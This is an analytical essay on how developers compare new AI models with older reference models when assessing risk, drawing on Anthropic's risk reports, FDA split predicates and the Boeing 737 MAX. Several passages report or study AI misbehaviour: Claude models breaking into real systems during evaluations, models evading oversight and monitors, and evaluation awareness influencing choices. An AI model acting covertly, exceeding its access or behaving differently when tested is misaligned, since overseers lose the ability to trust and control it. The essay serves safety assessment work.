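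The known-difference test could pass or fail the successor, depending on how the developer assesses the known increase in autonomy. If the developer considers autonomy by itself, it finds little harm and passes the model. It finds the overnight attack, and fails the model, if it considers what autonomy does in a model that can already exploit software flaws.

The scenario test is best at catching a new combination because it covers whole routes to harm. The older model could not carry out an overnight attack for a criminal with no training, so this scenario is materially different. But the result depends on how broadly the developer describes its scenarios. If the list contains only "a criminal uses the model to break into a company", both models share that scenario and the successor passes. In the known-difference test, the developer would then have to notice that the scenario has become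 much more likely. In Wisakanto and colleagues' terms, the scenario test suits pairs of abilities that enable a new route to harm, and the known-difference test suits pairs that amplify an existing one.

Developers must also include a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty, such as measurement errors or gaps in their knowledge of the reference model. This requirement covers the benchmark and known-difference tests but not the scenario test. It is hard to see how a margin could help there, because allowing for error in a score does not add missing scenarios to a list.

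The known-difference test mentions capabilities, propensities and safeguards, but not affordances such as tools. Elsewhere the chapter treats a model with different tools as a different version, and it compares single versions with each other. So a developer that gives an assessed model a browser has a new version to compare with the old one. Any extra risk from the browser falls under "other reasonable grounds", which a developer working quickly down the list of differences could overlook.

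A developer whose model passes all three tests does not have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk or publish a summary of its report on the model. This can save a lot of time. According to the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is a large part of the time between Anthropic's recent releases. But external evaluators are the people most likely to think of a scenario the developer has missed, so a developer that gets the scenario test wrong also loses one of the best chances to have the mistake corrected.

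If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference model, the developer has six months to find another one or to complete the work it skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime. At the current pace of releases, several models could come to depend on a reference model before anyone completed the skipped work.

An older model can remain the reference model even if the developer becomes somewhat less confident in it. For example, Anthropic's change in its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" would not by itself have disqualified a reference model, as long as the company considered "low" acceptable. Small changes like this can add up, especially if each model becomes the reference for the next.

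### One systemic risk at a time

Under Appendix 2, a developer decides whether a model is similarly safe for one systemic risk at a time, and it may use a different reference model for each. Suppose a developer has two older models. The first scores 70 on a cyber benchmark and 30 on a persuasion benchmark, and the second scores 30 and 70. A new model scores 70 on both, and all three do equally well on tests of general capability. If the developer compares the new model with the first older model for cyberattacks and with the second for harmful manipulation, the new model passes the benchmark test both times.

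But the new model can persuade a help-desk worker to reset a password, then use the account to exploit a flaw inside the company's network. The first older model couldn't get the password, and the second couldn't exploit the flaw.

A careful developer would still catch this. When it compares the new model with the first older model, the higher persuasion score is a known difference, and a cyber specialist could reasonably foresee that better persuasion makes some attacks easier. The chapter's wording also supports looking across domains. The chapter defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to such a risk "alone or in combination with other factors", includes both cyber offence and manipulation among the 14 capabilities for developers to consider, and acknowledges that the types of risk can overlap.

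So the rules make it easy, though not inevitable, for a developer to miss a risk that spans two categories. A company may well give cyberattacks to one team and manipulation to another. The cyber team may leave persuasion to the other team, and the manipulation team may be looking for propaganda aimed at voters rather than phone calls to a help desk. The developer can prevent this by putting the scenario on both lists. It can also require a single reference model for both risks. The new model would then fail the comparison with either older model, which is the right result because neither had both abilities.

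### Anthropic's periodic report and its updates

Anthropic compares each new model with an assessment of all its models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Risk Report covers every model the company has publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in an earlier report. For each threat, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards. It may analyse similar models together if it can justify the grouping. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Risk Reports overlap with system cards but also assess the overall level of risk.

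A system card comes out with each major release and describes any change the new model makes to the latest overall assessment. According to Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5, specialists write up their findings on the model's capabilities, colleagues comment, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the model affects the analysis in the latest Risk Report.

The policy requires a company to analyse a model between Risk Reports if it is significantly more capable than all the models the company has already analysed. This requirement could miss a new combination of capabilities. The invented successor is no better at cyberattacks than one older model and no better at long tasks than another, so a developer might decide that it isn't significantly more capable than both. The gap may matter less in practice because Anthropic can publish such an analysis voluntarily.

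One of the policy's four capability thresholds, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, combines several conditions. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for both autonomous action and subterfuge. Autonomy and subterfuge are capabilities, but reliance and access depend on how people use the model, so a newer model can meet the threshold without scoring higher than its predecessor on any test. For example, suppose an older model had enough autonomy and subterfuge but worked only in an isolated test environment. An equally capable successor that runs much of the company's research would meet the threshold, even though the older model did not.

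The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons also covers a whole task, taking a weapon from design to deployment. It applies if a well-resourced team could use the model to do this without the world-leading specialist they would otherwise need, one of only a few. None of the four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, so the policy has no similar clause for cyber skill combined with autonomy. Anthropic reports its cyber tests in a separate part of each system card.

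### The older models behind Opus 5

In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic compares the new model with different older models depending on the question. For alignment risk, it uses Mythos Preview as the baseline.

| Question | Older model | Finding for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability and alignment | Fable 5 | No more capable, no new concerns |
| Ability to act covertly | Mythos Preview | Lower, though higher than for some recent models |
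| Novel biological weapons | Mythos 5 | Similar or slightly better test scores, but weaker on a long task |
| Cyber skill | Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 | Between the two |
| Cyber safeguards | Fable 5 | The same, with one exception |
| Response to harmful requests | Opus 4.8 | Comparable |

Because Anthropic judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5 on biological weapons, it ran only automated tests, without expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) or uplift trials. On those tests, however, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better.

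The evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger came from a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to run a protein-design project by itself. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to another that is nearly identical. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice and got stuck checking its own work both times. In one run it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours.

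This experiment is a good argument for end-to-end tests, because component tests had made the two models look equal, but it is weak evidence that Opus 5 lacks an ability. Anthropic ran it once with Mythos 5 and twice with Opus 5, and acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale. Opus 5 also seems to have failed because of a habit rather than a missing skill. Better instructions might break the habit, and the final version of the model might not have it. A developer who skips human trials because a new model is weaker than an old one needs stronger evidence of that weakness than three runs. Anthropic did keep biological safeguards at the same level it had used for Opus 4.8.

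The exception in Opus 5's cyber safeguards creates a new combination of ability and permission. Fable 5 blocks ordinary users from searching source code for security flaws. Opus 5 allows it because Anthropic wanted to help its customers write more secure code, but still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers use more often. Sonnet 5 also lets ordinary users look for flaws, but Anthropic rates it below Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks.

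| Model | Cyber skill | Can ordinary users search source code for flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Below Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | No |
| Opus 5 | Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Yes |

Ordinary users can search source code with Sonnet 5, the weaker model, but can't use Fable 5, the stronger one, for this. Experience with these two models therefore doesn't show what happens when ordinary users can search source code with the stronger model.

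The interaction term may well be small, or even negative, because defenders can use the same searches to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Opus 5 is also well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks. Anthropic tested Opus 5 directly, and the UK AI Security Institute ran it on simulated networks. The decision may therefore have been correct, but the comparisons with older models add little to the support it gets from those tests and the argument about defenders.

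The choice of older model matters for alignment risk too. Anthropic rates the alignment risk of Sonnet 5 as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Yet Sonnet 5 was better aligned than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on most measures, and it almost never acted covertly without detection in tests of that ability. One likely reason for the higher rating is that a more capable model could do more damage if it acted against its developer's intentions. Another is that the detailed assessment gives a single risk rating for Anthropic's models in general, which is very low but higher than before Mythos Preview. Some of the increase may therefore come from stronger models and not from anything the company measured in Sonnet 5.

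Anthropic rates Sonnet 5 as riskier than Sonnet 4.6, but reports that it adds no significant risk beyond the level the company had already described for Mythos Preview. Other developers should also report both comparisons, because a reader who sees only the one with a stronger model could easily conclude that the risk hasn't changed since the last model of the same class.

A comparison with a stronger model can also hide a change in the number of users. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as offering nearly the intelligence of its Opus models at a lower price. Suppose a cheaper model is half as likely as a stronger one to help any given criminal, but four times as many criminals use it. It would cause twice as much harm, even if it scored lower on every test.

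### Split predicates in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical devices. Under its 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell many kinds of new device by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The FDA calls the older device a *predicate*, and it corresponds to the reference model in an AI comparison. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) contrasts this procedure with full premarket approval, in which a manufacturer must demonstrate a device's safety and effectiveness independently.

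To be substantially equivalent, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is different, the device must also be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA relies partly on its earlier judgement of the predicate, and it requires more evidence the more the two devices differ in ways that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

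With a *split predicate*, a manufacturer tries to meet these conditions using two older devices. It shows that its new device has the same intended use as one of them, and compares the new device's technology with that of the other, which has a different intended use. Suppose a company makes a heart valve with a coating that manufacturers have used only on hip implants. It cites an uncoated heart valve for the intended use and a coated hip implant for the technology. Neither comparison shows how the coating behaves in the bloodstream.

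The FDA rejects split predicates as inconsistent with the law, because a single predicate must satisfy both conditions. According to FDA Law Blog's *Choice of Secondary Predicate versus Reference Devices in a 510(k) Submission* (2022), the agency sometimes accepted split predicates before the 2014 guidance but has essentially stopped accepting them since.

Manufacturers may still cite several predicates in some cases. In one of the FDA's examples, a new dialysis catheter has an outer section like that of one older catheter and a tip like that of another, which is acceptable because all three have the same intended use. In another, a patient monitor combines several measurements, each of which has its own predicate. The FDA can accept the combination if taking one measurement does not interfere with the others. A third is a urinary catheter with a built-in thermometer, where neither part affects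 the risks of the other. In effect, the FDA lets manufacturers add up the risks of a device's parts when there is reason to think that the interaction term is zero.

An older device can also serve a more limited purpose, as what the FDA calls a *reference device*. Suppose a manufacturer makes a knee implant with a coating that is new for knees but not for hips. The manufacturer must use another coated knee implant as the predicate. Once it has shown that the new coating raises no different questions of safety, it may cite the hip implant to justify the methods it used to test the coating. AI developers could make the same distinction. An older model with different abilities can help show that a test is reliable, even when its record is not evidence that the new model is safe.

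It is unclear whether devices with several predicates cause more harm in practice. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR) Rate in 510(k) Cleared Devices Using Multiple Predicates* examined reports of problems with such devices, but the data were poor. The agency's computer systems could not reliably count the predicates in each application, and three devices with many reports strongly affected the average. Most reports also lacked the information needed to identify the exact product. The case against split predicates therefore rests on the law and the logic of the comparison.

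### How far the parallel holds

Allowing users to search source code with Opus 5 resembles a split predicate, because Fable 5 is the closest match for the model's cyber skill and Sonnet 5 is the closest match for what users may do with it. As with the coated heart valve, neither older product has both features.

Most of the other comparisons in the Opus 5 card are more like the patient monitor. Anthropic compares the new model with one older model on biological weapons and with another on responses to harmful requests, which are separate questions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are also the same underlying model, so comparing the new model with both is closer to comparing it with one model than the different names make it seem.

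However, AI models differ from medical devices in two important ways. A catheter has a definite intended use, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so there is no clear equivalent of the condition that both products have the same use. A patient monitor also has few parts, and engineers can check whether any of them interfere, whereas an AI developer has far more possible interactions to consider.

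A developer could reply that no single older model suits every question. If Anthropic had compared Opus 5 only with Opus 4.8, nearly every capability would have been higher and little of the old assessment would still have applied. If it had used only Mythos 5, it would not have known whether Opus 5 handles harmful requests as well as the model customers were already using. The developer could add that it tests the new model itself in every domain and uses the older models only to interpret the scores. The heart valve manufacturer, by contrast, wants to use two older devices in place of evidence about the new one.

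This is a good reply for scenarios that fall entirely within one domain. It is also a good reason not to copy the FDA's rule exactly, since banning different reference models would make the comparisons less informative. But it does not address scenarios that need abilities from several domains. A test of cyber skill and a separate test of covert action are both component tests, even if the developer runs them on the same new model. Neither shows whether the model could break into a system and stay hidden there.

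A developer can keep the advantages of using several reference models by choosing one for each hazard scenario instead of each domain. It first lists everything the scenario requires, including abilities, tools, permissions and users. It then looks for one older system that had all of these to at least the same degree as the new model, and checks that the earlier assessment covered the scenario and found the risk acceptable. If one exists, the old conclusion can carry over. If the requirements are spread over two or more older systems, the developer has to test the new model on the whole scenario or show that a safeguard would prevent the scenario.

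In the example of the four models, the older cyber model is a suitable reference for break-ins by skilled criminals, as long as the successor's autonomy doesn't help them attack more companies. The office assistant is a suitable reference for errors on long tasks, but no older model is suitable for unattended attacks. The developer can therefore carry over the estimates of 2 million and 1 million dollars. It has no basis for estimating the remaining 20 million until it tests the successor.

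## Checking which old safety claims the new ability undoes

Rereading the older cyber model's safety case could have shown the developer, before it ran any tests, that its estimate was incomplete. The safety case assumed that the model couldn't work alone for long. That assumption is false for the successor, so the developer needs a new argument for every conclusion that relied on it.

An *inability premise* is a step in a safety argument that holds only because the model cannot do something. Developers like these premises because they don't depend on a safeguard working, and nobody can trick a model into doing what it can't do. But such a premise fails once the model gains the missing ability.

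Real assessments contain them too. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on the judgement that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. Anthropic was more specific about Mythos 5.1 and novel biological weapons, concluding that the model could not replace a world-leading specialist because it rarely has new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, misjudges how reliable its technical claims are, and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Whoever assesses the next model can check whether it still has each of these weaknesses.

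Many inability premises do not mention the model's abilities. "A person approves every action" is a safeguard only while the model proposes few enough actions for a person to read. "Our filter checks every answer" is a safeguard only if the model writes in a language the filter can process. A developer can find such premises by imagining the same system with a model that is good at everything and checking which premises would no longer hold.

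This search also finds many of the interactions that the additive argument leaves out. Suppose a harm requires an old ability A and a new ability B, and no safeguard blocked it. The older model had A, so only its lack of B prevented the harm. If the old safety case covered that harm, it relied on that lack, whether or not anyone wrote it down. With twelve inability premises and five new abilities, the developer has 60 questions to answer, while one new ability and ten old ones have 1,023 possible interaction terms. The search will not find a harm that the old safety case did not cover, because the case has no premise about it.

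### Going through the old safety case

The check has four steps:

1. List every premise of the predecessor's safety case, including the unwritten ones. For each hazard scenario, the developer can complete the sentence "The older model did not cause this because...".
2. Mark the premises that rest on something the older model could not do.
3. For each new or stronger ability, ask whether it removes any of the marked premises. Then ask the same about all the new abilities together.
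4. Make a new argument for each premise that falls, and for every conclusion that depended on it.

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to answer customers and propose refunds, which staff approve. A newer model remembers earlier conversations, handles fifteen times as many cases, speaks forty more languages and often recognises artificial test data.

| Premise of the old safety case | What it rests on | New ability | Verdict |
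|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can't get at each other's details | The older model forgot each conversation when it ended | Memory | Falls |
| Staff catch wrong refunds | The older model proposed few enough for staff to check | Speed | Falls |
| A filter blocks improper answers | The older model wrote only in languages the filter can read | More languages | Falls for the new languages |
| Tests show how the model treats real customers | The older model couldn't tell test data from real data | Recognising tests | Weakened |
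| The model can't send money | The bank gave it no access to payments | None | Stands |

The first row contains an interaction. Suppose the older model gave in to about one in fifty customers who kept pressing it for information it should not share. The bank tolerated this because the model had access only to what that customer had told it. The newer model gives in equally often and its memory works well, so it passes both the old test and the new one. But its memory includes other customers' conversations, so a persistent customer can now extract what someone else said last week.

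In the second row, four employees have a combined 1,920 minutes in an eight-hour day. The older model proposed 200 refunds a day, which left them more than nine minutes to check each one. The newer model proposes 3,000, which leaves 38 seconds. The written procedure is unchanged and staff still approve every refund, but they can no longer check most of them properly.

The premise in the last row depends on an affordance rather than an inability, so it holds as long as the bank keeps payments out of the model's reach. A developer should therefore also check the unmarked premises whenever it changes a model's tools or permissions.

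Step 3 ends with a question about all the new abilities together because a premise can hold for each ability separately but fail when they are combined. Suppose the successor to the cyber model gains two abilities, working for twenty hours and recovering from failed steps. It may be able to finish the attack without a skilled person, whereas a model with only one of these abilities would still need that person because it would either stop after an hour or give up at the first failure.

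When a premise no longer holds, the developer can test whether the model is still unable to do something else that the harm requires. It can also add a safeguard, remove an affordance, or accept the extra risk and include it in the estimate. The bank, for example, might wipe the model's memory between customers. That would make the first premise true again, but the bank would lose the benefit of the new ability.

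Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model yet at cyber tasks, so it relies on safeguards to limit Fable 5.1, the version on general release. On most interfaces, requests that the safeguards flag go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. The safeguards triggered consistently across all the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. This argument now depends on what the safeguards catch rather than on what the model can't do. Fable 5.1 also deliberately lets ordinary users search source code for security flaws, which Fable 5 did not.

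It helps to decide in advance what test result would undermine a premise. Anthropic does this for its claim that no current model can fully replace its researchers. In one of its tests, CoBench, a model works in a snapshot of the company's systems and must find the causes of real problems that engineers have solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz's review of the company's August report, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Both scores support the premise. A score of 90 percent would not disprove it, since the true requirement may be higher than 85, but the company could no longer use the test to defend it.

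The biological premise has no such figure. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what kind of higher score would have crossed it.

A developer can also state which later models an assessment is meant to cover. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. If the developer defines this scope by listing what the assessment assumes a model cannot do, anyone can see when a new model falls outside it.

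### When the old estimate is out of date

So far, the check has treated the newer model as the older one plus some new abilities. But training also changes what was already there. If Δ is the change in the risk from the abilities and propensities that both models have, the correct sum is

R(new) = R(old) + Δ + r₁ + … + rₙ + the interaction terms

The additive argument leaves out Δ as well as the interaction terms. In the bank example, suppose training the newer model to be more helpful makes it give in to one persistent customer in twenty, up from one in fifty. The risk from this old weakness is then two and a half times as high, even if the bank turns the memory off.

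Anthropic found both improvements and regressions of this kind when it tested Mythos 5.1. The model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. If the safety case for an older model relies on the model asking for proof of authorisation, a developer can't assume that a new model will do the same just because no new ability appears to affect that behaviour.

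The older model's scores can also go out of date when the test changes, even if the model doesn't. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology knowledge test. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the previous version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). These differences are small, and Anthropic does not consider them meaningful. But a developer that compares a new model's score on the new version with an older model's score on the old version could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model, so it should run both models on the same version.

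Some premises were false from the beginning. Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months while the filters against bioweapon requests were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. This error didn't involve a new ability, so the four steps alone would not have found it. A developer that reuses a premise about a safeguard needs to confirm that the safeguard was running.

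### Anthropic's update for Mythos 5.1

Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August without finding that any particular claim had failed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

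In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz disagrees that the arguments supported "very low", because one of the claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and the total can't be lower than one of its parts. This is correct if "low" means the same thing in both places, but he also notes that the grades don't seem to be strictly defined. According to the changelog that Anthropic (2026) added to its system card for Mythos 5, the company itself had to correct the card's summary, which gave the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section had "very low".

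The August assessment rests on eight numbered claims. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it reviewed those claims and described what the new model changed. This is close to the procedure above, although Anthropic did not separately mark the premises about what the model cannot do.

| Claim in the August report | What changed with Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly | Better than any earlier model on some tests, but not on all | Not significantly weaker |
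| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | No sign of more risk than with Mythos 5 | Unchanged |
| 3. Severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | Less experience of using the model inside the company | Not significantly weaker |
| 4. Expected harm from unnoticed misalignment in particular situations is low | The same | Not significantly weaker |
| 5–8. Safeguards, the list of threats, and deliberate tampering | Nothing | No update needed |

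Claim 1 is an inability premise, and the new model made it somewhat harder to defend. Anthropic kept the claim mainly because its monitoring had also improved. The company uses one AI model to look for worrying behaviour in the records of others, and it had replaced Opus 4.6 with the stronger Opus 4.8 as the monitor. It compared Mythos 5.1 under the new monitor with Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), under the monitor used at the time. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining oversight than Mythos Preview had been.

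This is a legitimate way to defend the claim, because whether a model can escape notice depends on how it is monitored. But the premise used to depend mostly on the model's limits, and now depends more on a particular monitor. If Anthropic switched to a cheaper monitor, or used a model in places the monitor does not cover, it would have to revisit Claim 1 even if the model stayed the same.

For Claims 3 and 4, the weaker evidence was the alignment assessment, a set of tests and observations of the model's behavior. Staff had spent less time working with Mythos 5.1 than they had with Mythos 5 by August. Anthropic did not think this significantly changed its confidence, because several "convergent subclaims" support each claim.

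Claim 3 in the August report, for example, has four subclaims, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments in training models to misbehave, the way it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic considers unnoticed misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds, and "very unlikely" overall. The overall conclusion can be stronger than any single subclaim if the four lines of evidence are at least partly independent. If they were fully independent and each missed a serious problem 30 percent of the time, all four would miss it 0.81 percent of the time. If one got worse and missed it 40 percent of the time, that figure would rise only to 1.08 percent.

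However, a model that is good at hiding its behaviour could defeat several of these checks at once. Earlier models' clean record and the alignment assessment are reassuring only if misbehaviour would have been detected. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. If there is a 5 percent chance that the model can fool all four checks, the chance that they all miss a serious problem rises to nearly 6 percent, about seven times as high as before. Raising the 5 percent to 6 adds about a percentage point to the chance that they all miss it, several times as much as weakening one of the four checks would. The stronger monitor is therefore more important to Anthropic's argument than the convergent subclaims, because it supports the claim that many of the others depend on.

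The incidents are a reason not to assume the company would notice. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered the break-ins in its own evaluations only when it reviewed old runs, after similar problems had come to light at OpenAI.

### Weighing the weakened claims together

Anthropic concluded that alignment risk remained low because none of its updates implied a significant increase. It described no separate step for weighing the slightly weakened claims together. Such a step could matter because the August argument, as *Anthropic Risk Report* describes it, treats each kind of misalignment risk as the product of the chance that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that the company's safeguards fail to prevent.

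Small increases in several factors can greatly increase their product. If a release raises each of the three factors by 30 percent, it multiplies the risk by 1.3³, or about 2.2. After three such releases, the risk would be almost eleven times as high. If each grade stands for ten times as much risk as the grade below, the rating should have gone up by then, even though no single update looked significant.

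Anthropic's argument that safeguards would catch a misbehaving model is sensitive to small changes for the same reason. Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one. Suppose the monitor misses 20 percent of attempts by an older model and 30 percent by a newer one. If a plan takes three independent attempts, the monitor would miss all three 0.8 percent of the time for the older model and 2.7 percent for the newer one, more than three times as often. A developer would overlook this increase if it described the change in the miss rate as slight and didn't recheck the claim that monitoring would catch at least one attempt.

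There are good replies on Anthropic's side. A tiny risk that doubles is still tiny. Because the total risk is a product, a better monitor reduces it and can offset a weakness elsewhere. The August rating also included some allowance for doubt about the argument as a whole, and the September update kept it. But Anthropic made that allowance because of the incidents, so it can't also cover whatever each later model adds.

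A developer could weigh the claims together without precise figures. It would ask which of the weakened claims support the same conclusion, and which claims it would have to reconsider if all the weaker versions were true at once. It could then record whether it would still give the model the same rating.

The November system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 contains another such update. Mowshowitz calls it a "delta", meaning that it describes only changes, and tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk remains low. One of the November results again affects the alignment assessment. Anthropic found that in 43 percent of the records from an automated audit, the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure was 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation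 awareness* (cheema, 2026).

In the bank example, this is the fourth premise, that tests show how the model treats real customers. A higher figure does not show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour, so it is hard to know how much less to trust the audit. The September update had already reduced the weight of the alignment assessment for a different reason. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it can miss such a trend, so it should also compare each premise with the evidence it had when it first relied on that premise.

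### The Boeing 737 MAX

In a well-documented aviation case, engineers and regulators assessed changes to the Boeing 737 MAX one at a time and missed what they did together. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 in 1967, and certified the MAX in 2017 as a modified version of the same aircraft. Under FAA rules for changed products, a manufacturer has to show that the changes, and the areas they affect, meet current standards. Unaffected parts can often keep their older approval, much as a new AI model's assessment can start from its predecessor's.

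The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres, this made the nose rise more easily than the rules allowed. To correct this, Boeing added a flight-control function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the first design, MCAS acted only when sensors detected both a steep angle to the airflow and a high acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could then trigger it.

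The safety case for the function relied on an old assumption that if the stabiliser moved when it should not, the crew would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it, as pilots of earlier 737s had trained to do. This assumption was more reasonable for the older aircraft, on which a faulty angle sensor mainly produced false warnings and the standard example of unwanted stabiliser movement was continuous. On the MAX, the same sensor fault could produce the warnings and also make the function push the nose down, stop when the pilots corrected it, and push again five seconds later.

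The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the stream of alerts that the failure would set off. In AI terms, this was a component test of one step in the scenario. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and Boeing had evidence against this assumption. A 2020 investigation by a US House committee found that in 2012 one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

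The crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people in total. In both cases, a wrong reading from one angle sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, and the crew could not keep control.

The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel reported in October 2019 that the process for changed products had worked for individual changes but had not adequately addressed their cumulative effects, how the systems worked together, or human factors. Boeing's certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The information was spread over so many documents that it was difficult to tell whether the aircraft met the requirements.

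The panel's first recommendation was to revise the rules so that manufacturers and regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its flight and maintenance crews. The panel also asked for criteria for when an old design can no longer support current safety standards and the manufacturer must change it or apply for a new certificate.

An AI developer can apply both parts of this recommendation. Instead of the whole aircraft, it would consider the model together with its tools, its safeguards and the people who supervise it, such as the bank's four employees. For the criteria, it would set a rule before the next release for how many premises of the old safety case can fail before it writes a new one instead of updating the old one.

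When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required a version of MCAS that compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a steep angle, and can't overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator. Boeing and the FAA replaced an assumption about how pilots would react with limits on what MCAS could do.

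## Listing and testing the new combinations

The aviation panel's advice, to evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, is harder to follow for an AI model because its abilities can combine in so many ways. The EU code gives an idea of the number. In the copy that the Future of Life Institute publishes, the code lists 14 capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk:

1. attacking computer systems
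2. helping people acquire or spread chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
3. seriously and persistently infringing fundamental rights
4. manipulating, persuading or deceiving
5. operating autonomously
6. learning new tasks adaptively
7. planning, forecasting or strategising over long periods
8. reasoning about itself, including recognising tests
9. evading human oversight
10. copying or improving itself, or changing the system it runs in
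11. automating AI research
12. processing several kinds of material, such as text, images and audio
13. using tools, including operating a computer
14. controlling physical systems

Suppose an older model has 13 of these and its successor gains the last one. The new capability forms a pair with each of the 13 older ones and a triple with any two of them, for a total of 13 pairs and 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 triples. A combination of any size can include or leave out each older capability, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possibilities. One of these includes no older capability, so there are 8,191 new combinations. If each took the 20 business days that the code considers appropriate for most evaluations, a single team would need a year to test the pairs and about 630 years to test all 8,191 combinations.

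The exact count depends as much on the list as on the model. Leading models now have most of these capabilities to some degree, and a successor usually strengthens several at once. If it strengthens five, 55 pairs and 15,867 combinations include at least one of the five. The code also lists 10 propensities, as well as 13 affordances and other circumstances, such as the number of users. One new capability can combine with the 36 other sources in almost 69 billion ways. Some entries are themselves combinations. For example, a model that automates AI research has to plan, use tools and work autonomously.

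Most of these combinations add no risk. The developer needs to find the few that might and focus its testing on them.

### Reviewing the pairs

The simplest approach is to go through the new pairs one by one. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a method in which assessors describe a system by its *aspects*, which may be capabilities, areas of knowledge, affordances or the parts of society that the system affects. For each pair of aspects, assessors ask whether the two together could enable a new route to harm, amplify an existing one, or turn a risk into a different kind.

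For the successor to the older cyber model, part of such a review might look like this:

| What the older model could do | Result in the older model | Result with twenty hours of unattended work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit software flaws | Skilled criminals work faster | Untrained criminals can order a whole attack | Enables |
| Write persuasive messages | A fraudster has to manage each conversation | The model keeps hundreds of conversations going | Amplifies |
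| Fill in spreadsheets, with some mistakes | The user sees a mistake before relying on it | The model builds a night's work on the mistake | Transforms |
| Translate recipes | No harm | No harm | None |

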